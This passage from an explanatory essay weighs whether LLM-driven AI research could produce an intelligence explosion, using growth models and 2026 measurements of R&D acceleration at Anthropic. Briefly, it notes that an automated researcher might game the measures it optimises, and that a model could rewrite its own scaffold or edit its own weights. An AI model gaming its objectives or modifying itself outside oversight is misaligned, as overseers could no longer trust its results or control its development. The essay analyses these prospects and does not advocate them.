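times as much computation. If the new design matches the best humans at Byrnes's $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations, this brings the total to about $6 \times 10^{24}$, less than a third of what GPT-4 took. Plenty of companies could do that within weeks. Under the commenter's assumption, using Greenblatt's estimate of $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations for a lifetime of human thought, the starting point is $3 \times 10^{26}$ and the total is about $10^{29}$. That is a hundred times the $10^{27}$ that Greenblatt expected training runs to reach soon.

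So the two sides could agree about how ability grows with computation and still disagree about whether superintelligence follows in weeks or years. That depends on how inefficient the first successful version is. In the history of AI, first versions have usually been very inefficient, which favours the commenter. Byrnes replies that researchers would do the obvious work on efficiency early, while the design still looked irrelevant, and that 100,000 existing papers on the brain would help them with the details. This might happen, but his estimate of 0 to 30 person-years, which he offers as a guess, requires nearly all of that work to be finished before anyone notices that the design is important.

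### DeepMind's routes from AGI to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues ask what would remain to be done once AI reaches the level of a typical person. They count an AI as superintelligent only if it could outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and do so perhaps ten times as fast. They describe four routes to superintelligence, which could all contribute at once: more scaling, changes to the design, large groups of cooperating AIs, and AI systems that improve AI.

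The authors distinguish design changes that are evolutions of the current approach from those that are paradigm shifts. Continual learning, much longer context and better decision-making count as evolutions, because many people are already working on them with leading models. Some of these will be necessary even for human-level AGI. A paradigm shift would be something like a new architecture or a replacement for the usual training method. They expect people to look for one mainly if the current approach stops improving, and they think its timing is almost unpredictable.

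They find some theoretical support for the present approach in a definition of intelligence by Shane Legg, one of the authors, and Marcus Hutter, another:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is an agent, $\mu$ is any task that a computer could simulate, $V$ is how well the agent does on the task, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the task. The score therefore averages the agent's performance over all computable tasks, giving simpler ones more weight. The agent with the highest possible score, called AIXI, predicts the results of its actions as well as possible and plans accordingly. Later work suggests that the predictor could do most of what AIXI does, and that training a large enough network to predict could in principle approach the ideal.

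This makes "prediction plus planning" look reasonable, but no computer can run AIXI, and the theory doesn't establish how large a network would need to be. Yudkowsky's argument has the same gap between theory and practice, because showing what prediction rewards doesn't show what a real model learns. Genewein and colleagues call the case neither complete nor conclusive.

The most serious conceptual obstacle in their paper is the "abstraction barrier", an idea from their co-author Alexander Lerchner. LLMs learn concepts such as force and cause from people who had already derived them from the physical world. Suppose a modern model were trained on as much text as today's models, but the text contained only the science known before Newton. The authors think the model would be highly unlikely to reason its way to general relativity. If they are right, superintelligence may require machines that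 form new concepts from raw observations and test them in experiments, which can't run as fast as computers.

The thought experiment is a little unfair, because no human got from pre-Newtonian books to relativity by thought alone either. Getting there took generations of people using telescopes, prisms and magnets. A fairer test would give the model instruments and let it keep what it learned. Proofs in established mathematics cannot settle the matter, because mathematicians can produce them without instruments.

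A group of AIs might get around the barrier, or at least compensate for it. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the cost of running a given AI workload falls by a factor of four each year, so a job that costs $1 billion now would cost about $244,000 in six years. They find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level AIs, each running far faster than a person, would fall short of superintelligence. On that view, the missing parts only have to bring one system up to human level, because running many fast copies of it could then produce superintelligence.

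Copying works best when the copies can divide the work and correct one another. The paper leaves open whether a crowd of nearly identical LLMs would gain as much from cooperating as a group of people with different skills. A million copies could search a million places for a new idea at once. But if one copy can't form the concept the problem needs, or keep what it learned yesterday, the others can't either.

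## Could LLMs improve their successors without limit?

Even if no single LLM becomes superintelligent, a series of them might, with each model doing the research that produces the next. In the scenario known as "foom", this process would produce many generations in days or months. When GPT-4 appeared in 2023, some people who had thought foom almost inevitable began to doubt it because every new model needs its own training run.

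### Every generation needs a training run

An LLM might think of a better architecture in an afternoon, but somebody still has to train a network with that architecture from random weights. Outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months. At three months each, a developer could train only four successive generations a year, however clever the designer is. On this view, recursive self-improvement could still happen, but each step would take weeks or months instead of minutes.

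However, a model can improve without new weights by rewriting its scaffold, tools and instructions, which it can do in minutes. If these were poor to begin with, the gain could be sudden. The model could also edit its weights directly if it understood what they do, but working that out would probably take many expensive experiments.

AI could also shorten retraining. A tenfold gain in training efficiency would cut a three-month run to nine days, and an AI that designs its successors could favour designs that are quicker to improve. So far developers have mostly used such gains to train larger models, which keeps the runs long.

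Even an LLM that never changes could speed up the development of its successors. If it reasoned as well as a human researcher but 10 to 100 times as fast, it could do decades of work on theory and chip design in a year, and the results could make the next training run far cheaper. This speedup applies only to research that doesn't have to wait for experiments.

In a 2026 version of the argument, much of this is accepted, but the delay comes from learning instead. LLMs write at perhaps 100 times human speed, but they gain deep new skills through reinforcement learning, so those skills arrive with new models, every few weeks or months. A human researcher who gets stuck can spend a month getting better at the problem, whereas a team of LLMs has to wait for its successors. So even if LLMs automated the whole process of training the next model and made every improvement human researchers would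 have made, there might not be a sudden takeoff.

Superintelligence could still be near, because people or LLMs might invent a faster learner at any time. Companies could then scale it up quickly in the data centres they have built for LLMs. A design that needed less data would probably also need less computation to train, which would remove much of the delay.

### A loop that speeds up and a loop that slows down

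Training time limits how short each step can be. To ask whether the steps get shorter or longer as AI improves, economists use models of how research produces growth. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, asked when automated research would lead to a singularity, and later work on AI builds on theirs. The standard equation is

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,R^{\lambda}A^{-b}$$

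$A$ is the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a given set of chips, and the left side is its growth rate. $R$ is research effort and $c$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ is usually below 1 because added researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent $b$ measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as the easy ones run out.

Now suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers, so $R$ rises in proportion to $A$, and the growth rate is proportional to $A^{\lambda-b}$. Growth speeds up only if $\lambda/b$ exceeds 1. This ratio measures what Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls returns on cognitive reinvestment. Dearnaley's $k^2$ cost argument has a similar threshold.

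Each doubling of $A$ takes $2^{b-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before. The table compares two cases with $b = 0.5$ in which the first doubling takes three months.

| | $\lambda = 0.6$, so $\lambda/b = 1.2$ | $\lambda = 0.4$, so $\lambda/b = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes | 7% less time than the last | 7% more time than the last |
| First ten doublings | 22 months | 42 months |
| Eleventh doubling | 1.5 months | 6 months |
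| Unlimited doublings | 45 months | never |

In theory, the loop on the left ends in an explosion, but for the first year or two it would be hard to distinguish from ordinary progress. The ratio of $\lambda$ to $b$ determines whether growth speeds up, and the difference between them determines how quickly. With $\lambda = 0.6$ and $b = 0.2$, the ratio is 3 and the formula gives unlimited doublings within about a year. That is still much slower than the foom scenario in which everything happens within days.

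### When research also needs chips

AI researchers test ideas by training models, so they need computing power for experiments as well as time to think. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, therefore replace $R$ with a combination of labour $L$ and research computing power $K$:

$$F(K,L) = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

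$\gamma$ is the weight on computing power. The important quantity is $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace computing power. Good researchers can use less computing power by choosing experiments more carefully or running them on small models. If $\sigma$ is below 1, there is a limit to how much computing power they can replace this way.

Suppose both inputs start at 1 with equal weights. The table shows research effort when the supply of researchers grows but the supply of chips doesn't.

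| Researchers | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 1$ | $\sigma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times as many | 2.0 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 1 million times as many | 2.0 times | 1,000 times | 250,000 times |

At $\sigma = 0.5$, research effort can never more than double, however many AI researchers a lab runs. The limit with unlimited labour is $\gamma^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$, which rises steeply as $\sigma$ approaches 1. At $\sigma = 0.8$ the limit is a 16-fold increase, so a compute bottleneck can prevent an endless explosion and still allow a large acceleration.

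According to Whitfill and Wu, if $\sigma$ is above 1, an explosion requires the same condition as before, $\lambda/b > 1$. If $\sigma$ is exactly 1, the weight on chips makes the condition stricter, and it becomes $(1-\gamma)\lambda/b > 1$. If $\sigma$ is below 1, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. They consider this implausible because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

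Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate $\sigma$ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the labs bought far more of it per employee. A simple reading of these data gives an estimate of 2.58, which would mean that labs readily substitute computing power for labour. But models also grew, so an experiment near the size of a leading model became more expensive even as each calculation became cheaper. When they allowed for this, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

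The two estimates lead to opposite conclusions, and the data are too poor to show which is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed that every lab always used a third as much for research as for training. Later estimates suggest that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and other work outside the final training runs. The definitions differ somewhat, but the assumption strongly affects the second estimate, because it amounts to holding the number of near-frontier experiments constant.

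### Estimates on both sides of the threshold

It is easier to estimate $\lambda/b$ than either exponent separately. If software has improved at a steady rate, then $R^{\lambda}A^{-b}$ has stayed constant, which means that

$$\frac{\lambda}{b} = \frac{g_A}{g_R}$$

where $g_A$ and $g_R$ are the growth rates of software efficiency and research effort. If efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles, the ratio is 1.

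*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares the published estimates of the ratio. In a 2025 report for the research group Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson put it between 1 and 4. Davidson and Thomas Houlden later estimated 1.2 for computer vision, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Other researchers found 0.83 for computer chess and 1.89 for language models. Most of the central estimates are above 1, but nearly all the ranges include 1 or come close to it.

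Tadepalli objects that this standard approach treats quantity and quality as interchangeable. It implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model separates efficiency, the amount of research AI can do per chip on tasks it has mastered, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. An explosion needs both to improve, because tasks that people still do hold up research if only efficiency improves, and the same chips have to cover more tasks if only capability does.

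Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizons. From how long METR's tasks take people, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still have to do. Capability then improves more than three times as fast as an explosion requires. Efficiency has grown by 0.92 a year (in natural logarithms) and staff by 0.86, which gives a ratio of 1.07, just above the threshold. In simulations that allow for uncertainty in all the inputs, an explosion occurs 49% of the time. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49% probability, because the inputs are so uncertain and the model leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

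That omission could easily reverse the result. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.19. If experiments had half the weight in research effort and their computing power grew at that rate, $g_R$ would rise to about 1.03 and the ratio would fall to 0.90.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask how much a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity for the self-improvement loop to sustain itself. Gaining one point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency rises in proportion to research effort (a ratio of 1), that takes about 15% more effort, so each point would have to make research at least 15% more productive.

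To estimate the actual gain, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that the older model gave researchers no speedup and that today's models make them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey. Productivity therefore rose about 9% per point, since $1.09^{16} \approx 4$. A rise of 15% per point would have required a roughly tenfold gain in total.

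Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, so the true average is probably below 9%. But they also expect the return per point to rise as models improve, so a long-run average can't show whether the loop has recently become self-sustaining. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the last four points took productivity from double to quadruple its original level, they were worth about 19% each, which is over the threshold.

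### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic measures how much of its AI R&D is automated on a scale that Epoch AI proposed, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this as one of three ways to inform the public, along with measures of oversight and of how the company divides its computing power. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports the company's main figure, which is that Claude led 26% of the work. "Leading" means that Claude does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises.

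According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, sorted them into 378 detailed categories and had Claude rate how far AI had automated each. The share of work that Claude led rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously, but it was at least a collaborator in over 90% of it.

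The share of research work that AI does is a poor guide to how much faster the research goes. If a quarter of the work took no time at all and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about a third faster. But agents also do many things that nobody would have bothered to do by hand. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog calls the fraction of work done by AI a nearly useless measure because having AI changes what work a company does. Claude's share of the tasks at Anthropic could rise because the company now does more tasks that suit Claude.

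According to Anthropic's October securities filing, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic is not doing research 45 times as fast, because research also involves choosing questions, waiting for experiments and interpreting results. AI-written code may also be longer than necessary, and when code is easy to produce, people ask for tools and tests of little value.

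METR's Thomas Kwa nevertheless thinks that code output is evidence about research output. In the second quarter, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) finds that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's total output. For instance, if output depends on code to the power 1/3 and on everything else to the power 2/3, eight times as much code doubles output, because $8^{1/3} = 2$. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

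Asking researchers directly is no more reliable. In the survey behind the fourfold figure, Anthropic's staff judged their own productivity. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and found that it gave little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people find such things hard to judge. In 2025, METR had found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

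Anthropic has also compared Claude's research decisions with those of its staff. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. This comparison comes closer to testing judgement, but running a research programme involves more than choosing well between options.

### METR's estimate that Anthropic is moving twice as fast

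The most thorough attempt to measure progress itself is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how a small METR team spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. The team concluded that Anthropic has been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's capability index, the estimate is 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

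The team is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, without AI Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace, and AI multiplies that pace by about 1.7. METR thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025, which is compatible with nostalgebraist's suggestion that reinforcement learning gave a one-time gain.

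The estimate depends on how one analyses the benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that different choices give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's older models were better than their scores suggested, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR weighed it. But METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress accelerating further over the next year.

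METR's time horizons show rapid growth across the industry. A doubling every 3.6 months multiplies the horizon by ten in a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from earlier in the year, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets and could no longer expand so easily. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet.

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", met when AI plausibly makes progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has also crossed the "dramatic acceleration"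 threshold, and that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, draws a similar conclusion.

The pace could double once whether or not the loop is strong enough to sustain its own acceleration. A self-sustaining acceleration would continue even if labs stopped adding chips and people, but they have been increasing both two- to threefold a year or more. In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Some of today's acceleration may come from this rapid growth in spending on AI labour, which can't continue at that rate for long because the share can't exceed 100%.

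### Naam's case against an explosion

Ramez Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve AI and expects very fast progress by the standards of other technologies. But he argues in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) that this loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. His chart of the loop's strength refers to the model by Cunningham and colleagues. On their scale, a loop as weak as he describes would make research only 1.5% to 3% more productive for each index point, well below their figure of 9%. Over 16 points, it would multiply research productivity by 1.3 to 1.6.

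The most telling evidence comes from OpenAI, where token use per researcher grew 124-fold while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. That is about 7% more experiments for each doubling in tokens. Naam sees this as sharply diminishing returns. A shortage of chips for experiments could also produce this pattern, and that would support the case for a bottleneck. But the number of experiments, like the number of lines of code, doesn't measure the value of the work. If agents helped researchers discard bad ideas before testing them, the number of experiments could stay level while each one became more valuable.

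Naam also argues that better AI may be necessary just to keep up the present pace, and cites Anthropic's statement that more powerful AI has been key to doing so. In the growth equation, $R$ has to keep rising to offset $A^{-b}$. Smith mentions a compatible analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has sped up, but that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

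Naam's claim in September that progress showed no sign of accelerating has held up less well. METR's assessment came out in November, and even the low estimate of 1.4 times is an acceleration. This doesn't refute the rest of his argument, which is about whether the loop can sustain itself, but it suggests that the loop is stronger than 1.5% to 3% a point, at least at Anthropic. Naam said that forecasters have often underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same.

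### Does a million agents add up to a genius?

One obvious way to strengthen the self-improvement loop is to run more agents. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) argues that forecasts of an intelligence explosion greatly overestimate the benefit of doing so. In the experiments he reviews, adding agents helped to solve many problems faster but did much less to solve harder ones, and the gains sometimes stopped. He compares these results with the assumptions in explosion models at 100 agents, then extrapolates to a billion, where the two differ by orders of magnitude. Because he extrapolates over a ten-million-fold increase in agents, the exact size of that difference means little.

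Simple probability gives a reason to expect this pattern. If one agent has a chance $p$ of finding the crucial idea, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent agents finds it is $1-(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is one in a thousand, 10,000 agents will almost certainly find the idea, but if $p$ is one in a billion, a million agents have only about a one in a thousand chance. Copies of the same model are also far from independent, so they tend to miss the same ideas.

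In the growth equation, duplication lowers $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, 100 times as many agents speed up progress tenfold. With $\lambda = 0.2$, they speed it up only 2.5-fold. The published estimates of $\lambda/b$ come from periods when nearly all the researchers were people, who had different educations and hunches. If copies of an LLM duplicate one another's work more than people do, those estimates are too high for research by AI. But labs can use efficiency gains to make each agent think faster or for longer, which doesn't add duplicate work.

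The best counterexample is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Many people credit the solution, which took 88 hours, to a swarm of 10,000 agents. If every agent ran the whole time, they did about 100 years of work between them. This clearly shows the value of speed. Whether it also shows that more agents add intelligence depends on whether a single agent would have solved the problem in a century, which nobody can test.

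### Is AI research like mathematics?

Dwarkesh Patel, who long stressed how badly LLMs learn on the job, now expects superintelligence by 2030. According to Smith, Patel reasons that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics where AI went from useless to outstanding within a few years. Both reward persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, and in both a machine can check many of the results.

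Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, argues that even a narrow skill at AI research would produce general improvements. He is answering a common objection to automated research, that LLMs are still narrow, and he agrees that a model that solves famous mathematical problems still can't do his video editor's job. But researchers invented the transformer for translation and first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding, and both turned out to work much more widely. Patel imagines automated researchers compressing the progress between GPT-3 and GPT-6 into a single year.

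A critic, Cindy Wu, replied that most of the work is turning a vague idea of intelligence into a measure that a model can improve on without gaming it. Patel suggests several measures, including the loss on unseen text, how fast a model masters a new video game, and whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Each covers something important, but none is safe to optimise alone. The loss of OpenAI's models barely changed for two years while the models became far more capable, so an automated researcher aiming only at loss would have missed the gains from reasoning. METR's staff had also found models weak at designing good tests of AI, although the newest ones are close to useful.

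Wu also asked where the training data would come from. Patel answered that the people who improved pretraining data were machine learning researchers with no special knowledge of other fields. They found better ways to filter web pages and generate synthetic text, and AIs doing research could plausibly do the same. This is a good answer for pretraining, but a weaker one for work where the data must come from a particular laboratory or company.

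### A large jump that ends

No real quantity becomes infinite, so a formula that predicts infinite growth must fail at some point. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for growth that follows such a formula, and they call a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt".

They expect spurts because AI will be better at improving some parts of training than others. Suppose a training run has two necessary parts that each use half the computing power, and AI makes one of them a thousand times as efficient. The run still needs just over half the computing power it did before, so its efficiency only about doubles. Other improvements have a ceiling. A program that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double that. AI may also speed up progress on narrow, checkable skills such as optimising code, while broader skills improve at the old rate because they depend on scarce data.

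A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can also produce a large jump. Take the slowing case from before, with $\lambda = 0.4$ and $b = 0.5$, and suppose that software efficiency has been doubling once a year. AI then takes over the research and supplies 100 times the effort. Progress immediately becomes $100^{0.4} \approx 6.3$ times as fast. Each doubling takes longer than the last, but the first takes only about two months, and ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, take a little over two years instead of ten.

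The result is very different if chips limit the research. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and equal weights, research effort can at most double, so progress starts about 1.3 times as fast. It then slows sharply because better software adds no further effort. On the same chips, the ten doublings would take nearly 70 years. In practice, a lab would use the revenue from better AI to buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in their full model, but factories and power stations take longer to build than software.

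All these figures describe LLMs or their close relatives, so they don't rule out Byrnes's forecast of a different design that needs very little further research. They also show why an intelligence explosion could be dangerous even if it eventually stopped. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI which accelerates research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. Even that finite jump could produce new weapons and concentrations of power faster than governments are used to handling them.
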